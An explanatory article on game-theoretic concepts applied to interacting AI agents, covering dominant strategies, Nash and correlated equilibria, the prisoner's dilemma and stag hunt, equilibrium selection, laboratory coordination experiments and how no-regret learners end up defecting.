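# Nash equilibria, dominant strategies and the stag hunt in interactions among AI agents

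## What do dominant strategy and Nash equilibrium mean, and why apply them to AI agents?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the subject in the 1940s in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their account of play between self-interested parties mainly covered two-player contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In 1950 John Nash, a graduate student at Princeton, proposed a notion of equilibrium that applies to any number of participants and any mix of shared and opposed interests.

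A dominant strategy gives an agent a better outcome than any alternative, whatever the other agents do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Both ideas were developed to study people, firms and states. Researchers now apply them to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, such as programs that bid, negotiate or drive on someone's behalf. At present, a single company or user usually directs all the agents in a system. According to *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a June 2026 call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, different actors are beginning to deploy agents on shared infrastructure. Agents with different owners have no common objective, and game theory is the standard tool for working out what happens when they interact.

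### Players, actions and payoffs

In a game, each player chooses from a set of actions. Every combination of actions gives each player a payoff, a number that is higher for results the player prefers. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing an action. In a one-round game, the simplest strategy is to pick one particular action. When there are two players, a table called the payoff matrix fully describes the game.

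For AI agents, it is not obvious where the numbers in the table come from. They could come from the training reward. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical score, and training makes the high-scoring actions more frequent. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats this score as the payoff. A one-round game is then a training environment with one state and one step, in which several learners act at once and each receives its own reward. The numbers could also come from the goal in a prompt. A language-model agent is a large language model that chooses actions after someone describes the situation and its goal to it in words. This description may include a payoff matrix. Finally, the numbers could represent the interest of the user for whom the agent acts, whom economists call the principal.

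An AI agent's training reward, its prompted goal and its user's interests can differ. Economists have long studied a related issue, the principal-agent problem, which Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, describes as a potential mismatch between the interests of someone who acts and those of the person they act for. For example, a purchasing agent might be trained to close deals quickly and prompted to get the lowest price, while its user also wants the seller to deliver. The same negotiation then has three payoff matrices, which may have different equilibria. Any claim that an action is "the equilibrium" for a pair of AI agents therefore depends on an assumption about whose payoffs are in the matrix. An equilibrium computed from the user's payoffs may poorly predict what an agent does if it acts on its training reward.

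### Two games: the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the first game, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell shows the payoff of the agent choosing the row, followed by that of the agent choosing the column.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is as old as Nash's equilibrium, and Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, trace it to an experiment that the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the RAND Corporation in January 1950. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis advisor, saw their payoffs on a blackboard and made up a story in which a prosecutor gives each of two prisoners an incentive to confess, although both would do better if neither confessed than if both did.

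A best response is an action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is the best response in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, and the row agent does not need to predict what the column agent will do. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for the column agent.

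A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. In symbols, write $s_i$ for the strategy of agent $i$, $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everybody else and $u_i$ for the payoff of agent $i$. The combination $s^*$ is an equilibrium when

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative $s_i$. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one equilibrium, mutual defection. Mutual cooperation fails the test because either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by switching.

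Mutual defection is a bad equilibrium for both agents. Moving to mutual cooperation would raise both payoffs from 1 to 3, which is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one agent better off and no agent worse off. But an agent that switched to cooperation alone would lose a point. Garrido-Merchán's practical lesson for designers is that requiring only that the agents reach equilibrium would, in this game, produce a total payoff of 2 when 6 was available.

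The result also depends on what the agents are trained to maximize. If designers train both agents on the sum of the two users' payoffs, each agent scores 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one defects and 2 when both defect. Cooperating becomes the dominant strategy, even though each outcome gives the users the same payoffs as before.

The second game is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone.

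| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, an agent whose partner hunts stag gets 4 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. If the partner hunts hare, the agent gets 0 from hunting stag and 2 from hunting hare. The best response depends on the partner's action, so neither action is dominant. The game has two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes. If both hunt stag, an agent that switches alone drops from 4 to 3, and if both hunt hare, an agent that switches alone drops from 2 to 0. Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant because it gives every agent more than any other equilibrium does. Moving there from the hare equilibrium is a Pareto improvement, but the agents have to move together.

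The two games may need different remedies, though people often group them together as "cooperation problems". In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that is certain its partner will cooperate still gains 2 by defecting, so trust doesn't solve the problem. Trust is enough in the stag hunt, where an agent does best by hunting stag if it is certain its partner will too. With these payoffs, a probability of 2/3 is high enough. Baumann distinguishes two motives for defecting, greed and fear. Both are present in the prisoner's dilemma, but only fear is present in the stag hunt, since no agent can earn more by deserting a partner who hunts stag.

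### Mixed strategies and Nash's theorem

Some games have no equilibrium if every agent must settle on one action. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. The row agent wins a point from the column agent if the coins match and loses a point if they differ.

| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

From two heads, the column agent gains by switching to tails. The row agent then gains by switching to tails as well, after which the column agent gains by returning to heads, and the cycle continues through all four cells. The game therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies, where each agent chooses an action with certainty. It does have one in mixed strategies, where each agent chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the column agent shows heads with probability *q*, the row agent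 expects 2*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails. These are equal only at *q* = 1/2, and the same calculation gives 1/2 for the row agent's probability of heads. The only equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin, which gives each an expected payoff of 0. Garrido-Merchán points out that an algorithm that can store only a deterministic policy, one that always picks the same action in the same situation, cannot represent this solution.

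*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proves that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has an equilibrium if players may randomize over their actions. The paper says that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is therefore a combination that counters itself. To show that one exists, the proof considers the set of all combinations that counter a given combination. A blend of two best responses is also a best response, so each such set is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so if a sequence of combinations and a sequence of their counters both converge, the limit of the counters counters the limit of the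 combinations. These properties allow the proof to use a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, which guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set of counters and is therefore an equilibrium.

The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but doesn't describe how players would reach one. Whether learning programs do reach one is a separate question, with a less reassuring answer. The proof also doesn't settle which equilibrium players reach when there are several, a question game theorists call equilibrium selection. Nash remarked at the end of the note that in two-person games where one side's gain is the other's loss, any two equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs, "but this need not occur in general". In the stag hunt, one pure equilibrium gives each player 4 and the other gives each player 2. A report that two AI agents "converged to a Nash equilibrium" therefore does not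 establish that they did well.

Holt and Roth describe three uses for an equilibrium. First, it can serve as advice to all players, since any recommendation that was not an equilibrium would be bad advice for at least one of them if the rest followed it. Second, it can be the point where players who keep adjusting to each other settle. Third, it can be an agreement that holds without outside enforcement because keeping it is in each party's own interest. The first use suits language-model agents that reason about the game before they move, the second suits reinforcement learners, and the third suits agents that can exchange messages but have nobody to enforce their promises.

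Equilibrium does not reliably predict behaviour under any of these readings. Holt and Roth report that human players converge quickly to equilibrium in some laboratory games, but that equilibrium remains a poor predictor in others. People often cooperate to some extent in prisoner's dilemma experiments. Even there, the concept is useful because cooperation that is not an equilibrium is hard to maintain.

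### Correlated equilibrium and the traffic light

Nash's definition has the players randomise independently of each other. Drivers at a crossroads do better by coordinating, and *Correlated Equilibria* (Aaron Roth, 2025) uses them to introduce a wider concept, correlated equilibrium. Two drivers each choose to stop or go. A driver who stops gets 0, a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, and if both go they crash and get −100 each. In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver always goes and the other always stops and gets 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver stops with probability 100/101. Both expect a payoff of 0, and they crash about once in ten thousand encounters.

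A traffic light picks between the two pure equilibria with equal probability and shows each driver a colour. Each driver's expected payoff is then 1/2, and nobody crashes. No pair of independent mixed strategies can produce this pattern. Obeying the light is in each driver's interest, because a driver who sees red knows that the other sees green.

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions. All the agents know the distribution, and a device draws a combination from it and tells each agent only its own action. Every agent, on learning its action, does best to take it, provided that the others take theirs. For AI agents, the device could be as simple as a random number that both programs read before acting. In the stag hunt, a fair coin that picks between "both stag" and "both hare" gives a correlated equilibrium with an average payoff of 3 for each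 agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, because an agent told to cooperate always gains by defecting.

A coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a correlated equilibrium, is a joint distribution over actions in which no agent can gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Each agent decides whether to follow its recommendation before seeing it, so the recommendations need only be good on average. To show how bad a single recommendation can then be, Roth uses a game in which two agents each pick A, B or C. Each agent gets 1 if both pick A or both pick B, loses 1 if one picks A and the other B, gets nothing if only one picks C, and loses 1.1 if both pick C.

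The device chooses "both A", "both B" or "both C" with probability 1/3 each. An agent that follows it gets an average payoff of (1 + 1 − 1.1)/3 = 0.3. An agent that commits to A or B in advance gets 0 on average, and one that commits to C gets less than 0, so no agent would opt out beforehand. But an agent told to play C can expect −1.1 if it obeys and 0 if it does anything else. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium. The example needs a third action because the two concepts coincide when two agents have two actions each, as Garrido-Merchán shows.

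Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The broader two are easier to compute because they only have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly. Finding a Nash equilibrium can be as hard as finding a fixed point of an arbitrary continuous function. Large families of learning algorithms also approach coarse correlated equilibrium in their average play, but there is no such guarantee for Nash equilibrium in general.

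### Common interest, conflict and the field of cooperative AI

How much these concepts matter for AI depends on how often agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how far the players' interests align. In a game of pure common interest, whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the others' too. Two warehouse robots that share a single reward are in such a game, though they may still fail to coordinate if there are several equally good plans. In a game of pure conflict, one agent's gain always comes with another's loss. The textbook case is a zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which the payoffs in every cell add up to zero. Every game in between is a mixed-motive game.

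The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both mixed-motive games, though the stag hunt is easy to mistake for a game of common interest because both agents like the same outcome best. Their interests can still conflict. If both are hunting hare and one switches to stag, the switcher's payoff drops from 2 to 0 while its partner's rises from 2 to 3.

Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare. Their evidence is a catalogue of all games in which two players have two actions each and only the order of each player's preferences matters. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 576 pairs of rankings, or 144 games if we count those that differ only in the names of the actions as the same. The players have some interest in common in the overwhelming majority of these games, and exactly opposite rankings in only six. Pure conflict is even rarer with a third player,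 because two of the three can usually gain by working together, if only against the other.

The count gives every type of game equal weight, so it doesn't show how common pure conflict is in the real world. Dafoe and colleagues believe it is rare there too, but they didn't measure it. Even the prisoner's dilemma counts as a game with some common interest, though its only equilibrium is mutual defection. The catalogue does establish that most types of game leave room for joint gains, and Dafoe and colleagues had a fair complaint about AI research, whose most famous results with several players came from chess, Go, poker and StarCraft. In a rough analysis of citations, they found that about 10–15% of the citations of multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on situations of conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent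 research.

The paper is the founding statement of the field of cooperative AI, which it defines as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Alignment is a different task, that of making an AI system want what its principal intends. Cooperative AI takes the agents' preferences as given and asks how agents with different principals can do well together. Two perfectly aligned agents can still both defect if their users' interests form a prisoner's dilemma.

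According to GovAI's web page about the paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the paper led to the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation. In June 2026 the foundation joined several other funders in offering up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, as Google DeepMind announced in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Researchers still dispute the theory. According to the foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026), Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind argued at the August event that research must move beyond models of perfectly rational, adversarial agents. Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research spoke on equilibrium selection and proposed looking for interventions that improve the outcome without requiring anyone to predict which equilibrium the agents will choose.

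## What is the stag hunt, and how can one tell that AI agents are in one?

The stag hunt comes from a story in the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755). In it, people hunt a deer together, and each knows that the hunt depends on his staying at his post. But if a hare comes within reach, he will chase it without hesitation.

Rousseau did not say what a hare or a share of the deer was worth, or how likely the hunt was to succeed. Skyrms (2001) supplied these details in *The Stag Hunt*, an address to the American Philosophical Association. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the deer is worth 4, and a hunter who goes after the deer alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the other will stay, whereas Rousseau's hunter leaves because the hare is close.

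Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where one man's effort is wasted unless the other rows too. He also allows a variant in which a hare hunter does better if the other hunts stag, because nobody else is then competing for the hares. The running example is this variant, since a lone hare hunter gets 3 and two hare hunters get 2 each.

### How sure does a hunter have to be?

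Suppose an agent believes that its partner will hunt stag with probability $p$. Hunting stag then gives it 4 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, for an average of $4p$. Hunting hare gives an average of $3p + 2(1-p)$, which is $2 + p$. Stag is the better choice when

$$4p > 2 + p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The threshold $p^*$ is therefore 2/3. An agent that is 60% confident in its partner should hunt hare, for an expected 2.6 against 2.4.

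When the other agent hunts stag with probability exactly 2/3, both actions give the same expected payoff, so an agent loses nothing by randomizing. If both agents hunt stag with probability 2/3, each is playing a best response to the other. This is the game's third, mixed equilibrium. It gives each agent 8/3 on average, well below 4, because the two hunt stag together only four times in nine. It is also fragile, because if one agent becomes slightly more likely to hunt stag, the other's best response is to hunt stag every time.

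The same calculation works for any stag hunt. Let $R$ be the payoff when both agents cooperate (here, hunt stag), $P$ the payoff when both defect (hunt hare), $S$ the payoff of a lone cooperator and $T$ the payoff of a lone defector. Then

$$p^* = \frac{P - S}{(R - T) + (P - S)}.$$

An agent loses $P - S$ by hunting stag when its partner hunts hare, and $R - T$ by hunting hare when its partner hunts stag. In the running example these losses are 2 and 1, and 2/(1 + 2) gives 2/3 again.

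The formula assumes that agents care only about their average payoff. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) drops this assumption. Its agents give extra weight to good outcomes when a parameter β is positive and to bad outcomes when β is negative, and they consider only the average when β is zero. With the payoffs from the running example, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 0.16 for a risk-seeking agent with β = 1 and about 0.96 for a risk-averse agent with β = −1. Two agents that agree on the payoffs and the odds can therefore choose differently.

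### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory of how to choose between equilibria. Two of its criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance, are now standard. Payoff dominance favours the equilibrium in which both hunt stag. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the best response to a partner who chooses by flipping a fair coin. Against such a partner, stag gives 2 on average and hare gives 2.5, so risk dominance favours the equilibrium in which both hunt hare. Equivalently, hare is risk-dominant whenever the threshold $p^*$ is above 1/2.

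So the two criteria recommend different equilibria in the running example. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, discuss an argument for the stag that goes back to Thomas Schelling's work on tacit bargaining. The argument is that the players know they would agree on the better equilibrium if they could communicate, so they should be able to reach the same conclusion without communicating. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group, when each chooses alone.

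Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the problem with a bet. If you accept it, you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but accepting is worthwhile only if you are more than 90% confident that the stranger will accept too. Van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first. Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though they admitted that the justification was questionable. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and made risk the deciding criterion.

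The conflict between the criteria depends on payoffs that neither pure equilibrium ever produces. Suppose we change only what a lone stag hunter gets:

| Payoff of a lone stag hunter | Threshold $p^*$ | Risk-dominant action |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | 9/10 | Hare |
| −1 | 3/4 | Hare |
| 0 (running example) | 2/3 | Hare |
| 1 | 1/2 | Neither |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | Stag |

In every row, hunting stag together gives each agent 4, hunting hare together gives each agent 2, and both outcomes are equilibria. But in the top row, an agent needs to be almost certain that its partner will hunt stag before doing so itself, while in the bottom row a one-in-three chance is enough. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, stress that this threshold also matters for learning systems, because it helps determine which starting beliefs lead to which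 equilibrium. A designer may find it cheaper to compensate an agent whose partner doesn't hunt stag than to increase the reward for success.

The name "stag hunt" is therefore a poor guide to how hard cooperation is. In *NetworkGames* (2025), which gives language-model agents different personalities, the four payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The threshold is 1/3, so stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. The agents still cooperated only about 53% of the time. The tension between risk and reward that makes the usual stag hunt difficult cannot explain that result.

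### Why slight private doubt favours the hare

The definition of risk dominance treats the partner's choice as a fair coin flip, which can look arbitrary. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derived the criterion from a weaker assumption, that each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. They proved for games with two players and two actions that, as the errors shrink to zero, players who rule out dominated strategies are left with only the risk-dominant choice. A strategy is dominated if some alternative gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

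Morris and Shin (2000) work through a two-investor example in *Global Games*, and the same steps apply to the running stag hunt. Suppose that anyone who hunts stag receives a bonus θ, which may be negative, on top of the usual payoff. The running matrix is the case θ = 0. If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, stag beats hare by $θ + 3p - 2$. Each agent has only its own estimate of θ, which contains a small random error. Before the agents receive their estimates, every value of θ in a wide range is equally likely.

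1. An agent whose estimate is below −1 hunts hare, because stag would not be worth it even with a partner certain to join in.
2. Now take an agent whose estimate is −1 or a hair above. Its partner's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, and a partner with an estimate below −1 hunts hare. The agent can therefore give its partner at most about a 1/2 chance of hunting stag. At those odds stag falls short of hare by 1.5, so this agent hunts hare too.
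3. Both agents can work this out, so the boundary below which everyone hunts hare moves up, and the reasoning starts again from the new boundary. An agent at a boundary $x$ expects stag to beat hare by at most $x - 1/2$, so the boundary keeps rising until it reaches 1/2.
4. The same thing happens from the other end. An agent whose estimate is above 2 hunts stag whatever its partner does. An agent at that boundary gives its partner at least a 1/2 chance of hunting stag and joins in, and the boundary falls until it also reaches 1/2.

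In the end, an agent hunts stag if its estimate is above 1/2 and hare if it is below. When the true bonus is 0 and the errors are tiny, both estimates are close to 0 and both agents hunt hare, even though each is practically certain that hunting stag together would be an equilibrium. They are each unsure what the other has seen, and what the other thinks they have seen. Morris and Shin point out that real players need not go through all these steps, because a player who simply treats its partner's two actions as equally likely makes the same choice.

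The theorem holds only if the players' private errors are small compared with the uncertainty they share beforehand, as Yildiz shows in *Global Games*, a set of lecture notes from MIT. If both shrink together, the cutoff can fall anywhere between the extremes, depending on what the players expected in advance, and either equilibrium can result. Two trading programs that estimate returns from their own data come fairly close to meeting the theorem's assumptions. But two language-model agents that read the same payoff table in their prompts have no private errors about it, so the theorem is no reason to expect them to choose hare.

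### Larger groups and the weakest link

Hume thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand could not. Some current experiments with AI agents use groups large enough for his worry to be relevant. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), ten language-model agents repeatedly choose between hunting stag and hunting hare. A hare is worth 12. The stag is worth 20 to each agent if all ten hunt it; otherwise, those who hunted it get nothing.

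With two agents, these payoffs would give a threshold of 60%. With ten, an agent has to be 60% sure that all nine others will hunt stag. If the others decide independently, each has to be about 94.5% likely to hunt stag.

Van Damme and Carlsson compared theories of equilibrium selection in the stag hunt. With two players, all of them switch from stag to hare when a hare is worth half a share of the stag. With more players, the theories switch at different values. If the hunt needs everyone, Harsanyi and Selten's version of risk dominance switches at 38% of a stag share for three players and about 18% for ten, and the threshold approaches zero as the group grows. Werner Güth's rule switches at one half for any group size, which Güth saw as a possible weakness. The hare in the ten-agent game is worth 60% of a stag share, so both rules select it.

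People have played a richer version of the stag hunt, called the weakest-link game, in the laboratory. Each player chooses how much effort to put into a shared project, and the lowest effort in the group determines how well the project does. The classic experiment is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes its design and results in detail.

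The subjects were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, who chose an effort from 1 to 7 in each round without communicating. Each received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Everyone earned $1.30 if they all chose 7 and $0.70 if they all chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everybody chooses it, and everybody prefers the equilibrium at 7.

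| Group | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 people | 10 cents | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| 14–16 people | None | 96% reached the highest effort by the fifth round |
| 14–16 people, cost restored | 10 cents | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Mostly pairs, same partner throughout | 10 cents | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
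| Mostly pairs, new partner each round | 10 cents | Effort drifted with no clear trend |

Almost everyone chose high effort in the series where effort was free and so carried no risk, which makes it unlikely that the subjects simply misunderstood the game. The problem in the large groups was that subjects doubted the others would choose high effort. Considering only efforts 1 and 7, a player should choose 7 if the chance that everyone else does so is above 1/2. In a group of sixteen whose members choose independently, this requires each of the other fifteen to choose 7 with a probability of about 95%.

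Group size alone does not explain why pairs cooperated more than large groups. People who kept the same partner could also influence what that partner did later. When partners changed every round, effort neither collapsed nor climbed reliably. The payoff rule matters as well. In a related experiment by the same researchers, payoffs depended on the group's median effort, so one cautious player could not ruin the result for everyone. Groups of nine then nearly always settled on the first round's median instead of falling to the lowest effort.

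### Estimating a payoff matrix from agents' behaviour

When a prompt states the agents' payoffs, one can check directly whether those payoffs satisfy the inequalities. Most environments for reinforcement learners have no payoff table, and an agent may take a thousand small steps, none of which is labelled "cooperate". *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate a table for these environments, building on earlier work called empirical game-theoretic analysis.

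They used two simulated games. In Gathering, two players collect apples for a reward of 1 each. A player can also fire a beam at its rival, and a rival hit twice disappears for a while, leaving all the apples to the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. A wolf can capture it alone, but both get a higher reward if they are close together when it is caught. The players were independent learners, meaning each maximized its own reward and treated the other as part of its environment.

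1. Obtain cooperative and uncooperative policies, where a policy is a rule that selects an action for each situation. Leibo and colleagues trained agents under different conditions. Where apples were plentiful and being hit cost little time, the agents learned to be fairly peaceful, and these policies served as the cooperators. Agents trained with scarce apples and long removals learned to fire often and served as the defectors. For Wolfpack, the cooperators came from settings with a large team bonus and a large capture radius.
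2. Pair the policies in the environment under study: two cooperators, two defectors, and one of each.
3. Play many episodes and average the rewards. This yields the four payoffs $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$.
4. Check the inequalities. For a social dilemma, mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection ($R > P$), better than being a lone cooperator ($R > S$), and better than taking turns at exploiting each other ($2R > T + S$). There must also be either greed ($T > R$) or fear ($P > S$).

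Leibo and colleagues call an environment a sequential social dilemma if it passes these checks from at least one starting state. The dilemma is a stag hunt if it involves only fear, a prisoner's dilemma if it involves both fear and greed, and chicken if it involves only greed. In chicken, each player would most like to defect against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst result.

In Gathering, most of the settings that produced a dilemma produced a prisoner's dilemma. Wolfpack produced all three games, depending on the capture radius and the team bonus. So even in a simulation designed around hunting, the fact that two wolves do better together is not enough to identify a stag hunt, and one has to measure the payoffs.

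The closer the payoffs are, the more precisely one has to measure them. If the payoff of a lone hare hunter in the running stag hunt rises from 3 to 3.9 and the other payoffs stay the same, there are still two pure equilibria, but the threshold rises from 2/3 to about 95%. If it rises to 4.1, hare becomes the dominant strategy and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. An evaluator who measures a payoff of 4.0 for each of two cooperators and 3.9 for a lone defector, each with a margin of error of 0.2, can't tell which of the two games the agents are playing.

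A designer can also use this sensitivity to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the running example, a penalty of 2.5 for defecting against a cooperator cuts a lone defector's payoff from 5 to 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The resulting stag hunt has a threshold of 2/3. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the agents still have to trust each other, but an agent that is confident enough that the other will cooperate now does better by cooperating too.

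Researchers have since applied similar tables to language models. *CoopEval* (2026) reports payoffs for a "metagame" in which each player selects a language model to play on its behalf, so the rows and columns are models instead of cooperative and uncooperative policies. Users face a similar decision when they choose an agent, since the best choice may depend on which agents other people choose.

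### What a two-by-two matrix leaves out

In a payoff matrix, cooperation is a single decision that both agents make at the same moment. In a real environment, an agent can watch what its partner is starting to do and change its own behavior. Cooperation also comes in degrees. In the game Gathering, Leibo and colleagues had to choose cutoffs for how often a policy fires its beam to classify it as cooperative or defecting, and policies between the cutoffs belong to neither group.

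There may also be several ways to cooperate. Some wolves in Wolfpack learned to meet first and then hunt together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. A payoff matrix with a single row marked "cooperate" doesn't distinguish between these methods. If two cooperative agents have learned incompatible methods, their joint payoff could be low even though neither is selfish or distrustful. Someone looking only at average payoffs might mistake this coordination problem for a weak incentive to cooperate.

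The matrix also doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. Leibo and colleagues compared agents with smaller and larger neural networks, and found that the larger networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that defecting is the harder policy in Gathering, because aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, while cooperating is the harder policy in Wolfpack, because hunting as a pack is harder than hunting alone. Both environments can produce a prisoner's dilemma matrix, so this difference could not have been predicted from the matrix alone.

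The choice of policies can change the type of game. Suppose that two agents play the running prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with a 60% chance of another round after each one. If the only policies are "always cooperate" and "always defect", the total payoffs form another prisoner's dilemma. Suppose instead that "always cooperate" is replaced by a retaliatory policy, which cooperates until the partner defects and defects from then on. Two retaliators expect a total of 7.5 each. An agent that always defects expects 6.5 against a retaliator, so exploiting a cooperator is no longer the better choice. Two defectors expect 2.5 each, and a retaliator that meets a defector expects 1.5. This is a stag hunt with a threshold of 1/2. Skyrms makes the same point with slightly different payoffs. An evaluator who tested only unconditional cooperators and defectors would record a prisoner's dilemma and miss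 the equilibrium in which both agents cooperate.

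## Do learning agents find dominant strategies, and when does that help?

Learning in a game is harder than learning alone because the other agent may be learning too, so the best action may change over time. A dominant action avoids this problem because it is best whatever the other agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example, defecting always earns at least 1 more than cooperating would against the same move by the partner, so a learner's experience always favours defecting.

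### How often can a good learner cooperate?

A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, given the moves its partner actually made. A no-regret algorithm has regret per round that shrinks to zero in the long run, whatever the partner does. This is a fairly weak guarantee in general, but in the prisoner's dilemma it means that the share of rounds in which the learner cooperates also shrinks to zero, because defecting always earns more than cooperating against the same move.

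Suppose a learner cooperates in $N$ of $T$ rounds. Always defecting would have earned it at least 1 more in each of those rounds and the same in the others, so its regret $R(T)$ is at least $N$. Dividing by $T$ gives

$$\frac{N}{T} \le \frac{R(T)}{T}.$$

The share of cooperative rounds cannot exceed the average regret. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general version of this bound. If one action beats every alternative by at least α in every round, the share of rounds in which a learner plays the alternatives is at most its average regret divided by α.

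Multiplicative weights, a common no-regret algorithm, starts with equal weights on all actions. After each round it multiplies each action's weight by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is what the action would have earned and $\eta$ is a small step size. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 5 and a well-chosen $\eta$, its expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most $5\sqrt{(T \ln 2)/2}$. For 10,000 rounds this is about 294, so the learner cooperates less than 3% of the time. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser bound for the same algorithm, which would allow cooperation up to 4.2% of the time.

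The algorithm moves away from cooperation sooner than the bound requires. Defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating in every round, so its relative weight grows by a factor of at least $e^{\eta}$ each time. With the step size used for the 3% figure ($\eta \approx 0.0047$), the probability of cooperating is below 1% after 1,000 rounds.

The agents have learned successfully, but the result is bad for both, and a better learning algorithm would only bring them to mutual defection faster. If each partner cooperates in less than 3% of rounds, neither agent can average more than about 1.12, while mutual cooperation would have given each of them 3. Regret doesn't measure this loss because it is calculated with the partner's moves held fixed, and defecting was the better response to those moves.

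The same thing can happen to learners without a regret guarantee. In an experiment in *History Matters* (2026), two agents took turns deciding whether to give up a small reward to give the other a large one. Both were independent Q-learners, which estimate the long-run reward of each action from their own experience, and both learned never to help. The bound does not cover a language model that picks its move from a prompt without learning from payoffs, and some of these models cooperate even when defecting is the dominant strategy.

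### Dominated actions when no action is dominant

Low regret rules out less in games without a dominant action. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, give an example in which two agents with no regret play only dominated actions. Each agent chooses A or B and earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Each action also has a copy that works the same way but always pays a little less, say 0.1, so the original strictly dominates it.

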